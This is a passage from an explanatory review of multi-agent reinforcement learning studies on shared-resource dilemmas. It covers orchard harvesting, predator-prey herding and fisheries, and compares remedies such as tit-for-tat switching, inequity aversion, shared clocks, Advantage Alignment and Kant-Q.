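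On the closed map, selfish agents thrived in Melting Pot but depleted the orchard in *SocialJax*. The Melting Pot agents had a memory of earlier steps, saw the map as coloured pixels and learned by different algorithms. The two layouts also differ. Nobody has shown which of these differences explains the conflicting results, and Guo and colleagues caution against direct comparison, partly because the code for the original Melting Pot agents is not public.

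### Why did the 2017 agents recover?

The later tests changed several features of the 2017 experiment at once, so they can't show which change prevented a recovery. We can still rule out some explanations and estimate how much others might matter.

**Slower growth.** Apples grow back at most half as fast on the later maps:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step, 2017 | Chance on later maps |
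|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.025 |

Regrowth slowed most in patches that were almost empty. With one apple left in the five-square patch, a second grows after about 25 steps at the 2017 rates, but after about 250 at the later ones. Agents that have nearly emptied an orchard are therefore much less likely to see it recover within an episode, and so less likely to learn what helps it recover.

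In 2017, a hit put an agent out of play for 25 steps. In a third-party version of the Melting Pot orchards, *Commons Harvest*, a hit agent waits only 4 frames before returning at a normal starting point, according to the documentation. The beam in this version reaches 3 squares, compared with 10 or 20 in 2017. *Melting Pot 2.0* gives no removal time for the orchard maps, and Guo and colleagues say that a hit agent reappears but not how soon.

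If the wait in *SocialJax* is equally short, tagging there can do little to reduce the number of harvesters. Suppose each of seven agents hits another once every 50 steps in play. By the earlier formula, an average of 4.7 agents would remain in play if removals lasted 25 steps, and 6.5 if they lasted 4. This calculation leaves out the time a hit agent loses walking back to the apples.

Slow growth and short removals together would make it much harder for an agent to learn that tagging leads to more apples. Suppose an agent uses tagging to remove its only rival from a patch with two apples left, then leaves the patch alone until the rival returns. At the 2017 growth rates, the patch has a 53 per cent chance of gaining an apple during a 25-step removal. At the later rates, the chance is 31 per cent for a 25-step removal and 6 per cent for a 4-step removal.

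Short removals would do less to weaken the defence of a room. On the partnership map in Melting Pot, an agent that is hit always reappears outside the apple-growing area and has to get past any guard to return. This may be why selfish agents could succeed on Melting Pot's closed map but not on its open one, though it doesn't explain why they failed on the closed map in *SocialJax*.

The 2017 agents used Q-learning with a fixed share of random actions, so they still fired occasionally after learning that the beam was useless. When apples became scarce, some of those shots would have benefited the shooter. PPO encourages some variety but has no fixed share of random actions, so an agent can almost stop using the beam while apples are plentiful and then have few chances to discover its value later.

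This explanation is a conjecture, but there is some evidence that the algorithm matters. Caftory and colleagues saw the recovery with the 2017 type of learner but not with a different algorithm. But the algorithm can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and Silva's agents also used a form of Q-learning and had a beam, and their returns fell without recovering.

In the main *SocialJax* results, all seven agents use one neural network, which could make it hard for one of them to specialise as a guard. But when Guo and colleagues gave each agent its own network, the training curves were essentially the same. The selfish agents in Melting Pot also had separate networks and still stripped the open map. Sharing a network is therefore an unlikely cause of the depletion.

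**Training length.** Too little training is unlikely to explain the later results. The 2017 agents began to recover after about 1,500 episodes, whereas each Melting Pot agent trained for a billion steps, or about a million episodes of 1,000 steps. The PPO settings that Guo and colleagues published for the river-cleaning game in *SocialJax* use 300 million steps. Episode counts are not strictly comparable, however. With the *SocialJax* settings, PPO collects 256 episodes before each round of updates, so the agents go through only about 1,170 rounds.

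The discount factor doesn't explain the difference either, since it was 0.99 in 2017, in Melting Pot and in the published *SocialJax* settings. It is unclear whether the *SocialJax* agents tried tagging at all, because Guo and colleagues measured returns and remaining apples but not hits. A measure like peace would show whether the agents stopped using the beam or used it without benefit.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

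Two of the three NIPS reviewers asked Perolat and colleagues to release their code so that others could reproduce the results. One also asked for the number of training runs, which was missing. Both requests matter more now that later tests have produced different outcomes.

The closest attempts at replication, by Caftory and colleagues and by Dougherty and colleagues, gave mixed results from single runs. Dougherty and colleagues kept the 25-step removals but built their own version of the game instead of modifying DeepMind's.

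Other programmers have since published their own versions. *commons game* uses a newer form of Q-learning and a different type of neural network, so a different outcome would not necessarily count against the 2017 result. *cpr appropriation* is closer to the original. It has 25-step removals and the same four group measures, and it includes the original type of learner as well as several newer ones, including PPO. It also lets users change the removal time or disable the beam. Training many groups with both Q-learning and PPO, at removal times of 25 and 4 steps, would show how often the recovery happens and whether it depends on the beam, the algorithm or both.

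## Can learners hold back without removing rivals?

Small groups of learners can hold back without removing rivals, at least in one kind of simulation. In two studies from LMU Munich, predators that earned reward only for catching prey learned to leave some alive to breed. The first study had a single predator, so it had no rivals. The second had two or three, and any of them could catch prey that another had spared.

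### One predator and a breeding herd

In *Towards Ecosystem Management from Greedy Reinforcement Learning in a Predator-Prey Setting* (2020), Ritz, Hohnstein and colleagues put one predator and up to ten prey in a walled square 30 units wide. The prey followed a fixed rule for fleeing and did not learn. Each prey could produce a copy of itself after 100 steps if the predator was more than 10 units away. The predator's only reward was 10 points per catch.

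In earlier trials, predators had learned to wait only once they could already navigate and hunt, so the researchers split the training into two stages. In the first, the prey could not breed. They stood still at first, and the researchers gradually raised their speed. In the second, the predator faced one to three prey that moved at full speed and could breed. Each episode ran for 500 steps even if the predator caught all the prey, so a predator that did so early got no reward for the remaining steps.

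The researchers compared the learning predator with three hand-written ones. The first, a greedy predator, always chased the nearest prey. The second did so half the time and otherwise moved at random, and the third chased only when at least two prey were alive. The learner did about as well as the greedy predator after the first stage of training, and caught more prey than any of the three after the second stage.

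A clumsy hunter can spare prey by accident, as the untrained agents in the 2017 orchard spared apples, so the half-random predator was a useful comparison. Random moves helped the greedy predator somewhat when prey fled as a swarm. When prey scattered, the predator did much better only once about 70 per cent of its moves were random, and its results then varied widely.

Learning to wait depended on both the discount factor and how many past observations the predator could use. The table gives the average catch per episode, starting from a single prey, for the best ten of twenty predators trained at each setting:

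| Past observations | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 1.69 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 80 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Where the average is just above 1, most predators ate the first prey before it bred. Where the average is near zero, the prey bred about ten times per episode in most cases, but the predators hardly caught any, so these averages don't indicate restraint either. The best predators, at γ = 0.99 with 20 observations, allowed about four births per episode.

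### Was it foresight?

The predator's patience is surprising with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A prey left alone becomes two after 100 steps, but two catches 100 steps from now are worth only 0.73 of a catch now, so a predator that could catch its only prey immediately should do so. Waiting is better only if γ is above about 0.993. This calculation leaves out the time spent chasing, and waiting could still be better if a lone prey took much longer to catch than one in a group.

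Two further tests suggest that the predator had learned a rule based on the number of prey instead of weighing later catches against present ones. When the researchers stopped the prey from breeding, the predator still spared at least one, although it no longer gained anything by doing so. When they made a single prey breed more slowly, the predator waited longer before its first catch. At a breeding time of 500 steps, two later catches are worth about a hundredth of one now, so a predator comparing the two would have stopped waiting. Ritz and colleagues conclude that the predator responded to the size of the prey population, not to a fixed waiting time.

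The predator did learn this rule, which worked well in its training conditions. But its behavior shows that a learner can keep holding back after the conditions that made restraint worthwhile are gone.

How fast the resource grows also matters for groups. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* models a resource that users preserve indefinitely in equilibrium if it regrows fast enough, and deplete if it doesn't. Laboratory tests of the model indicated that favourable ecological conditions were necessary but not sufficient for people to manage the resource well.

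### Two predators learn to keep a herd

*A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ritz, Ratke and colleagues, 2021) extended the simulation to two and three predators that learned independently. Each predator trained with PPO (γ = 0.99), the algorithm from the later orchard tests, for 7,000 episodes of 3,000 steps. For most results, the researchers trained 20 models per setting and tested each 20 times. With PPO, a single predator learned to keep a herd without the two-stage training, and it usually caught more than the hand-written predators.

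In a demonstration with two predators and at most six prey, the predators could not hunt at first, and all six prey survived to the end of an episode. Later in training, the predators hunted well and left none. Finally, they learned to keep about two alive.

The first two stages resemble the naivety and tragedy phases in the 2017 orchard, but the recovery was different. By default, the predators could not disable one another and could survive a whole episode without food, so both were present throughout. The herd survived because the predators hunted less. Consistent with this, they nearly always accelerated at full power early in training but later alternated between waiting and moving fast.

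To measure this behaviour, Ritz and colleagues defined the herding ratio as the share of episodes that end with one to ten prey alive. Ending with none counts as over-hunting, and ending with eleven, the most the simulation allows, counts as a failure to hunt.

The ratio doesn't distinguish deliberate restraint from mediocre hunting, since a pair of predators that catches prey slowly may also finish with a few left. It also records only the final count, and in principle, resource users who know when an episode will end should take everything just before it does. In the simulations in *Human Adaptive Behavior in Common Pool Resource Systems*, users stop cooperating as the end approaches, and the resource collapses. The predators could not plan for the end in this way because their observations did not include a clock.

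### How hunger and scarcity change the result

The researchers started two predators with two, five or ten prey and varied how long the predators could survive before their first catch (200 to 2,000 steps). Each catch extended a predator's life by a fixed amount.

Herding was most common when the predators started with few prey and had plenty of time before starving. Ritz and colleagues suggest that predators with a small herd experience the consequences of over-hunting early in an episode. With ten prey, they can collect a lot of reward before running out. But predators that started with two prey and little time did not herd at all, because they risked starving while they waited for the prey to breed.

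Starvation also complicates the comparison with tagging because it can remove a rival permanently. If one of two predators starves, the survivor has the herd to itself, which is the easier problem from the first study. The herding ratio doesn't show how many predators were alive at the end, so some of the herding under starvation could have come from a single survivor. Ritz and colleagues leave open whether predators might learn to collude and let others die. The runs without starvation are therefore better evidence of shared restraint.

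In some runs, a predator could stun another by colliding with it while facing it. The researchers expected more stunning when prey were scarce, as with the beam in Gathering, but found no significant relationship. The predators learned to avoid collisions, because a stunned partner meant fewer catches.

One reason may be that these runs rewarded hunting together. The predators were slower than the prey, and any predators close to a catch split the 10 points, so a rival was also a useful partner, unlike in the orchard. Stunning was also riskier than firing a beam, because two predators that collided head-on stunned each other. The result doesn't show that predators would leave a rival alone if they could remove it at little risk and didn't need its help.

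### Hunting together is something else

Group hunting and herding are both forms of cooperation, but predators that hunt well together can wipe out the prey faster. Ritz and colleagues therefore measured group hunting separately, as the share of catches made when all the predators were within a set distance of the prey.

With two predators, this share ranged from 0.22 to nearly 1. It was higher when the predators were slower, the prey could see farther or the set distance was larger. With three predators, it never exceeded about 0.59, but the standard was stricter because a catch by only two of them did not count. Making the prey harder to catch did not solve the problem, because the predators then too often failed to catch anything or to maintain a herd.

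The researchers plotted herding ratios only for two predators. They report that three predators could also herd, but their detailed results for three cover group hunting and the number of catches. The evidence for restraint is therefore stronger for two predators than for three.

### Does a shared loss explain the restraint?

Ritz and colleagues suggest that when one predator catches the last prey, the others lose as much as if they had caught it themselves, because nobody will catch anything again. All of them might then learn to avoid this outcome.

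The explanation is incomplete because only the predator that catches the last prey gets the reward, so the usual commons incentive remains. A predator that has watched a rival catch the last prey could just as well learn to catch it first next time.

A simple condition shows when sparing it would pay. Let V be the total value today of everything the group would later catch from the surviving herd, measured in catches. If n predators share those catches equally, and the others also spare the last prey, one of them gains by sparing it when

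V/n > 1

With V = 4, for example, this holds for two or three predators but not for twelve. A larger group also has more members that might eat the prey anyway. If each of the other predators has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, V must exceed 2.2 for two predators, 3.7 for three and 38 for twelve.

At γ = 0.99, however, a herd that provided one catch every 100 steps forever would have a V of only about 0.6. By this calculation, even a lone predator should eat the last prey if it can catch it immediately, so the shared loss can't fully explain why two predators held back.

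Part of the explanation may be that the last prey was hard to catch. Ritz and colleagues note that prey escape more easily when there are fewer other prey in the way. If chasing a lone prey takes a long time, a predator gives up little by waiting for the herd to grow. Twelve predators could surround it quickly, which would make the last catch more tempting and reduce each predator's share of later catches.

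Nobody tested more than three predators in this simulation, but Willis and colleagues' larger groups collapsed in the orchard, which is consistent with a limit on group size. Giving twelve predators a larger habitat with more prey would raise V, and each one's share of later catches might then be as large as in a small group. But each would still have to rely on eleven others, and they might have to slow down long before only one or two prey were left. To test how robust the restraint is, researchers could put a greedy predator in with a trained one and see whether the trained one keeps sparing prey.

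### When patience is enough

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) uses a model to show when self-interested users should conserve a resource that might collapse. The users cannot identify, reward or punish one another. Each can only decide whether to cooperate in a prosperous environment, knowing that defection makes collapse more likely.

*Dynamic Interactions*, a university course chapter by Barfuss, works through the case of two users with numbers chosen to resemble climate change. A user who cooperates contributes 5 a year, which the model multiplies by 1.2 and splits between the two. If both cooperate, each gains 1 a year. A user who defects while the other cooperates gains 3. Each defector adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of collapse. After a collapse, both users receive m a year, which is usually negative, for 10,000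 years on average.

If the other user cooperates, defecting brings an extra 2 this year but adds a 1 per cent risk of losing 1 − m in every year that follows. Because recovery is so slow, cooperating is better, to a close approximation, when

2 < 0.01 × (1 − m)/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the right-hand side equals 1 − m, so a year after the collapse must be worse than −1. A second threshold marks the point at which cooperating pays even if the other user defects. These are the values that Barfuss's exact formulas give:

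| Discount factor per year | Cooperate if the other does: m below | Cooperate whatever the other does: m below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | −5.0 | −9.8 |
| 0.99 | −1.0 | −5.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.8 | −4.2 |

Above the first threshold, the users face a tragedy of the commons if preventing the collapse is worth it for them jointly. Between the two thresholds, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so each user's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Below the second threshold, cooperation is the only equilibrium, a situation Barfuss and colleagues call a comedy of the commons.

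In larger groups, the collapse must be worse for cooperation to be worthwhile. If twelve users divide the same total risk, each adds only a sixth of a percentage point, and cooperation at γ = 0.99 is worthwhile only if m is below about −26, compared with −3.5 for three users. Barfuss and colleagues found that in large groups the critical impact per user approaches a fixed value, so the total impact must grow roughly in proportion to the number of users.

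Even perfectly patient users sometimes have no incentive to hold back. An exercise in the same course on *Dynamic Interactions* describes a case closer to the herd, where users affect one another only through the environment. Suppose careful use earns 0.5 a round, intensive use earns 1, and everyone earns nothing after a collapse, which lasts 10 rounds on average. A perfectly patient user who switches to intensive use gains 0.5, but if this causes a collapse, the user loses the 1 for that round and about 5 in the rounds that follow. Restraint is therefore better for the user only if switching adds more than 1/12 to the probability of collapse. If twelve users contribute equally to that probability, none can add more than 1/12, so restraint doesn't benefit any of them individually.

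A predator that eats the last prey is certain to end the herd, however many other predators there are. It therefore has a stronger reason to hold back from the final catch than from a catch that only adds slightly to a shared risk. Holding back is harder in a large group because each predator gets a smaller share of future catches and must rely on more rivals to do the same.

### Can learners find the cooperative outcome?

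Barfuss's thresholds describe incentives that learners might not discover. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that a set of policies is stable under common forms of Q-learning and actor-critic learning if every action it prescribes is strictly the best response to the others' policies. (An actor-critic learner adjusts its policy directly, using separate estimates of how well its actions turn out.) Learners that start close enough to such policies tend to settle on them.

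For two players, the researchers studied a game in which cooperating costs c and gives the other player a benefit b, which is larger in a good environment (A) than in a degraded one (B). Any defection degrades the environment for the next round, and mutual cooperation restores it. Cooperating in both environments is stable when

γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

With a cost of 1 and benefits of 3 and 1, for example, the players need a discount factor above 0.5.

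They also derived a limit on group size. In a group of k, each contribution is multiplied by r_A in the good environment or r_B in the degraded one, then divided equally. The chance that the environment degrades equals the share of defectors, and it recovers only if everyone cooperates. Provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, cooperating in both environments is stable when

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

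If r_A = 4, r_B = 2 and γ = 0.99, the limit on group size is 5.98, so a group of five can sustain cooperation but a group of six can't. More patience barely helps, because the limit stays below 6 for any γ under 1. With r_B still at 2, twelve learners would need an r_A of just over 7. This limit is specific to this game, but it shows why a result for two or three patient learners may not hold for twelve.

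Geng and colleagues also found that Q-learners can appear to cooperate without an incentive. In a one-shot game where defection always pays more, learners that start with high estimates and explore too little may keep cooperating because they rarely correct their estimates. The cooperation disappears when they explore enough. Something similar might have happened in the predator simulations, where restraint seemed to exceed what the discount factor justified. Training the predators with more exploration would test this.

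More exploration can also help learners escape a collapse. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed two actor-critic learners in an environment that degrades after any defection and then has a 5 per cent chance of recovering each round. At γ = 0.9, both cooperation and defection could be stable. With little exploration, only about half of the starting policies led to cooperation, and learners with a strong enough preference for defection kept defecting. With moderate exploration, every starting policy led to cooperation, because exploration weakened the preference for defection. With too much, the learners acted too randomly to keep cooperating reliably.

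## How much must be built in before learners cooperate?

In one simulated fishery, agents needed only a shared clock to learn to take turns. Other remedies add more: a rule for retaliating, a reward for something other than the harvest, or a learning method that accounts for the other agents. The agents still have to learn how to harvest, and under some of these remedies they also learn how much to take.

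### Tit-for-tat with learned moves

A tit-for-tat player has to know which moves count as cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma the moves are labeled, but an agent on a grid can only step and turn. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, let agents learn what counts as cooperating and defecting, and hand-coded only the rule for switching between the two.

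They trained agents for the same two-player game in two ways. Agents that earned only their own rewards supplied a selfish policy, and agents that each earned the sum of both players' rewards supplied a cooperative one. The finished agent carries both policies and starts with the cooperative one. After each of its partner's moves, it estimates how much the partner has gained by not cooperating:

D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*)

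Here a is the partner's actual move, a* is the move the cooperative policy would have made, and Q is the partner's expected return if both cooperate from then on. The agent estimates Q for each move by simulating the game many times from that move. When the running total of D passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. If the partner has gained 1 point, for example, and loses 0.05 points in each step of mutual selfishness, the punishment must last more than 20 steps. The agent then resumes cooperating whatever the partner did in the meantime, so two such agents don't keep retaliating in turn after a mistake.

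In Coins, one of the test games, a player gains 1 point for taking any coin and loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of its colour. Two selfish agents averaged 2 points each, two unconditional cooperators averaged 68, and two agents with the switching rule averaged 63. Against the switching agent, a selfish partner earned 32 points and a cooperative one earned 65. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried a stricter rule that punished forever after the first move that differed from a*. Two agents with this rule earned only 2 points each, because a player can walk to a coin in many harmless ways and the rule treated all but one as defection.

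A new selfish learner paired with the switching agent in Coins learned to cooperate, while learners paired with an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it.

All of this involved two players. In a commons, punishing by harvesting selfishly would hurt every user, as ordinary tit-for-tat does. The switching agent also needs to know its partner's rewards and be able to simulate the game.

### Envy and guilt as rewards

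A designer can instead change what agents want and leave the strategy to them. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from behavioural economics for people who dislike unequal payoffs. Agent i, in a group of N, learns from

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The first penalty, which works like envy, applies when others are ahead of the agent, and the second, which works like guilt, applies when the agent is ahead. Because agents pick apples at different moments, the penalties compare running totals in which older rewards fade. Every agent can see everyone's total. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. At those values, an envious agent that is 2 points behind each of the others loses 10 points of reward at that step, while a guilty agent that is 2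 points ahead loses 0.1.

They tested this in Harvest, a five-player orchard much like the one from 2017. An agent hit by the beam loses 50 points instead of being removed from play, and the agent that fired loses 1. Ordinary selfish learners overharvested even with this beam. Adding envy to one of the five agents made the harvest sustainable, whereas adding guilt to all five helped only slightly.

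The formula contains nothing about apples or regrowth, so five agents with equal shares of an empty orchard would incur no penalty. Envy helps because the agents that get ahead are usually the ones overharvesting. An envious agent has an immediate reason to fine them, long before the damage to the orchard reduces anyone's rewards. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy penalty, the benefit disappeared.

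With this remedy, the group picked many more apples, but the fines cancelled a large part of the gain. The size of the fines may also explain why they worked here when fines alone did not help people in the laboratory. There, a fine took from its target only twice what the player who imposed it gave up.

The agents still learned whom and when to fine, and how to avoid being fined. But the designers chose the preference, decided how many agents would be envious and made everyone's earnings visible.

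### A clock with no connection to the fish

In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) added a shared signal to a simulated fishery without changing the agents' rewards or learning algorithm. The signal is a number that cycles in a fixed order, for example 1, 2, 3, 4, then 1 again. Every agent sees the same number, which carries no information about the fish. Each agent chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1. Apart from the signal, it observes only its own last effort and catch, not the stock or the other agents.

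If S is the size of the unfished stock and E the total effort, the agents catch a fraction E/(2S) of the fish, up to the whole stock. At the growth rate used in most of the tests, the fish that remain can multiply by at most e, or about 2.72, in one step. The stock therefore lasts only if

(1 − E/(2S)) × 2.72 > 1

In one setting with four agents, total effort must stay below 2. If all four fished at full effort, they would catch all the fish in a single step.

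Without the clock, the agents all fished at every step, at about 40 per cent effort. With it, two learned to fish when the clock showed 1 or 3, and the other two when it showed 2 or 4. In another run, two agents with a three-number clock took turns on the first two numbers and both rested on the third, which gave the fish time to recover. Turn-taking lowers the effective population size, as tagging did in the orchard, but here the agents step aside without anyone forcing them.

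An agent whose turn it is to rest could still fish. In the four-agent setting, scarcity makes this a bad idea because a third agent fishing at full effort would cut the stock by about 86 per cent in one step. One extra agent fishing in a fleet of 64 would do far less damage. The agents learned the convention, but this doesn't prove that no agent could have gained by breaking it.

Danassis and colleagues tested groups of up to 64 agents. On average, the clock widened the range of scarcity in which the stock survived by 46 per cent and raised the total catch by 258 per cent. A few very large gains, up to 3,306 per cent, pull up the average for catch. The gain fell below 10 per cent once fish were plentiful. The cycle length did not have to match the group size. Groups of 32 agents benefited from cycles of 23 and 41 as well as 32, probably because longer cycles left room for periods of rest.

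At the scarcest settings, the agents depleted the stock with or without a clock. Agents trained with DDPG, another learning algorithm, did not fish sustainably at any setting, so the choice of algorithm mattered here too.

### Learning rules that account for other learners

In opponent shaping, unlike independent learning, an agent accounts for how its actions will change what the others do as it learns. In LOLA (2018), an early method, each agent works out the other's next learning step and adjusts its own behaviour to influence it.

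Advantage Alignment gets a similar effect with a small change to ordinary learning. PPO reinforces actions according to their advantage, which is how much better they turn out than the agent's average in the same situation. *Advantage Alignment* replaces agent 1's advantage A₁ with

A₁ + w × P₁ × A₂

where A₂ is the other agent's advantage at the same step, P₁ is the discounted sum of agent 1's own earlier advantages, and w is a weight. Suppose agent 1 leaves an apple, at a cost of 1 to itself and a benefit of 1 to the other agent, and w = 1. If things have gone well for agent 1 so far and P₁ = 2, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, and leaving apples becomes more likely. If things have gone badly and P₁ = −2, the total is −3, and it becomes less likely.

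This is a form of reciprocity, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma the agents learned to play much like tit-for-tat without having it coded in. With more than two agents, A₂ becomes the sum of all the others' advantages, while P₁ stays the same. The extra term therefore can't target the specific agent that caused the harm, and tit-for-tat has the same weakness in a commons.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* reports the best commons result for this approach, in the open Melting Pot orchard with two overharvesting strangers. On a scale where random movement scores 0 and a baseline exploiter about 1, the best training run averaged 1.63, and no other method averaged more than 0.94. In a separate bargaining game, agents trained with PPO on summed rewards did well with one another but had never learned to retaliate, so selfish agents exploited them.

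The method's extra term makes some equilibria easier to reach than others. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* that it systematically biases learning towards cooperation. Bad outcomes are still possible, because the term averages zero at any Nash equilibrium and so doesn't push agents out of overharvesting once they have settled into it.

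Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy in which companies can spend capital on limiting climate damage that threatens all of them. At the default settings, even extreme rewards for climate-friendly investment barely changed the outcome, so there was hardly a dilemma to solve. In a version with one company and one investor, the company spent substantially more on prevention only once that spending was about 30 times as effective as the default. With several companies, the researchers made it 70 times as effective, so that prevention benefited the group but was still not worthwhile for each company individually. Agents with Advantage Alignment then ended up with the most total wealth. They spent less on prevention than PPO agents with climate incentives and reached the same final climate risk. The method therefore worked outside the orchard game, though in a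 game the researchers had adjusted to contain a dilemma.

An agent can use its account of another agent's learning to exploit that agent or to cooperate with it. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models trained to shape an opponent consistently did better than that opponent. In one game, the shaper averaged 2.98 points a step and its opponent averaged 1.01. By contrast, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used Advantage Alignment to train language models that cooperate and are hard to exploit.

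### Can varied partners replace the special rule?

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) object in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that most opponent-aware methods hard-code assumptions about how other agents learn. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The agents could remember the whole game but did not know whom they were facing. Half the time the opponent was another learner, and half the time it followed a fixed, randomly drawn strategy defined by five probabilities of cooperating.

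The learners came to cooperate with one another. Weis and colleagues traced this to three steps:

1. Facing many different strategies, an agent learns to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and adapt to it.
2. An agent that adapts is open to extortion. Its opponent can defect just often enough that cooperating is still the best reply.
3. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

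Agents ended up defecting both when they trained only against other learners and when they knew from the start whom they were facing. This supports the explanation, since the agents didn't need to work out their opponent's strategy in either case.

The result is impressive for ordinary learning, but it covers only two players who see each other's every move. An orchard agent would have to infer the strategies of several others from partial views of their harvesting, and if it tried to extort them by overharvesting, it would hurt all of them.

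### Kant-Q: learning only from matched steps

Kant-Q, which Bharadwaj and colleagues introduced in 2026, has the most built in. It uses the economist John Roemer's idea that each person should take the action they would want everyone to take. When all the agents are in the same position, this amounts to finding the best policy for all of them to share.

Each agent keeps an ordinary Q-learning table, but the entry Q(s, a) is the value of everyone taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent observes its own reward, the next state and a single "match bit", which is 1 if all the agents chose the same action. If the bit is 1, the agent makes the usual Q-learning update to that entry; otherwise it changes nothing. In the five-fisher lake with γ = 0.9, the entry for taking 10 tons each from a full lake approaches 100. The entry for 15 tons each approaches 96, because the lake then needs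 a month of rest, and the entry for 20 tons each approaches 20, because the fish are gone. No entry covers taking 50 tons while the others take 10, so the agent can't learn that this would earn it more.

This also removes the moving-target problem. When all five fishers take 10 tons from a full lake, each gets 10 tons and the lake refills, whatever the others have learned. Their learning affects how often this step occurs, but not its outcome. Each agent is in effect solving a single-agent problem, so the standard convergence proof for Q-learning applies. The expected update shrinks the distance between any two tables to at most γ times its previous value, so agents that start with different random tables approach the same one. The proof requires that every entry keeps getting updates and that the step size α shrinks at a suitable rate.

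When agents explore independently, most table entries get almost no updates. There were eight possible catches and half of all actions were random, so the chance that all five fishers picked a particular catch that none of them currently favoured was (1/16)⁵ at a given step, or about one in a million, and training lasted a million steps. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also used shared exploration, in which the agents start from the same random seed and all try the same random catch at every step. After training, each agent follows its own table.

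| Training method | Five fishers: months, tons each | 200 fishers: months, tons each |
|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12, 120 | 12, 120 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4, 50 | 1, 20 |
| Independent Q-learning | 1, 20 | 1, 20 |
| Q-learning on the group's average reward, 50% random | 12, 2 | 5.4, 48 |
| Q-learning on the group's average reward, 10% random | 12, 113 | 1, 20 |
| Friend-Q | 1, 20 | not run |

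With shared exploration, Kant-Q matched the best common policy exactly at both group sizes. Five agents that learned from the group's average reward came close when they explored little, but they split the fish unevenly, with an equality score of 0.70. When they explored more, they learned to catch almost nothing, probably because the others' random catches already overfished the lake during training. Friend-Q agents assume the others will help them, so each looks for the joint action that is best for itself. This requires an entry for every combination of catches. With five fishers, that is 32,768 entries per state, compared with eight for Kant-Q.

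Kant-Q's update matters less in the fishery than the table suggests. Under shared exploration the match bit is always 1, so a Kant-Q agent makes exactly the same updates as an ordinary independent Q-learner. The baseline learners explored independently, but if they had used the same random seed, they would have learned the same sustainable policy. Much of the success therefore comes from synchronized exploration, which is another use of a common signal.

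The repeated prisoner's dilemma provides better evidence for the update itself. Two Kant-Q agents that explored independently learned to cooperate, while two ordinary Q-learners defected. With only two agents and two actions, matches are common enough to learn from.

Kant-Q has no defence against an agent that doesn't share its reasoning. Suppose four fishers follow the learned policy, which is to take 10 tons each from a full lake, 5 from a lake of 80 tons, and nothing from a lake of 20 or 40. The fifth takes 50 tons whenever the lake holds at least 80, waits two months for it to recover, and empties it in the last month. Under the fishery's rules, the defector would land 240 tons over the year, twice what it would get by cooperating, and the other four would get 25 each. The four never detect the defection or retaliate, and because they stop fishing when stocks are low, the lake recovers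 for the defector.

### Is this hand-coding again?

Designers who have to supply a switching rule, a sense of envy or a table with no room for cheating may seem to have brought back the hand-coding that learning was meant to replace. This objection has merit, but it applies much more strongly to some of these methods than to others.

One way to judge a method is to ask whether the same design could have ended in depletion. Agents given the clock could still deplete the resource, and at the scarcest settings they did. Nothing in the clock favours turn-taking over any other response, so the agents developed that convention themselves. With Kant-Q and shared exploration, agents provably reach the best common policy given enough training. That success isn't evidence about whether selfish learners would discover cooperation, because the designers ruled out the selfish alternatives.

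Even so, Kant-Q agents learn how much to catch without being told how fish breed, which the designer of a hand-coded strategy would need to know in advance. If the fish tripled each month instead of doubling, the best steady catch from a full lake would rise from 10 tons to about 13. A fixed rule of 10 tons would miss the extra fish, while Kant-Q agents could find a better policy from the catches on their list. Agents with the tit-for-tat switch would also learn new cooperative and selfish policies if the game changed, and only the rule for switching between them would stay the same.

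Weis and colleagues give the most direct answer to the objection, because their agents cooperate without a special learning rule or reward. But the designers still chose the training partners. These included strategies drawn at random from all possible probabilities, some of which are close to tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. Without this mixture, the learners defected. The training partners therefore supply part of what other methods build into the agent.

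When agents have different owners, whether a selfish owner would choose a method matters more than how much it builds in. Such an owner might choose the tit-for-tat switch, because in Coins an agent that used it earned more alongside a new learner than a purely greedy agent did. Kant-Q suits copies of one system under one owner, but an owner who expects everyone else to use it can do better by deploying a defector. Guilt has the same problem, since Hughes and colleagues found that guilty agents are easy to exploit and that nearly the whole group must share the trait. With Kant-Q and guilt, the people who design the agents therefore face the commons problem themselves.

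Designers don't have to build in a dislike of inequality if selection can produce it. Hughes and colleagues suggested evolving populations of learners to see whether this trait would emerge, though a trait that leaves an agent with fewer apples would first have to survive competition with agents that lack it.

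## What happens when agents can be born and die?

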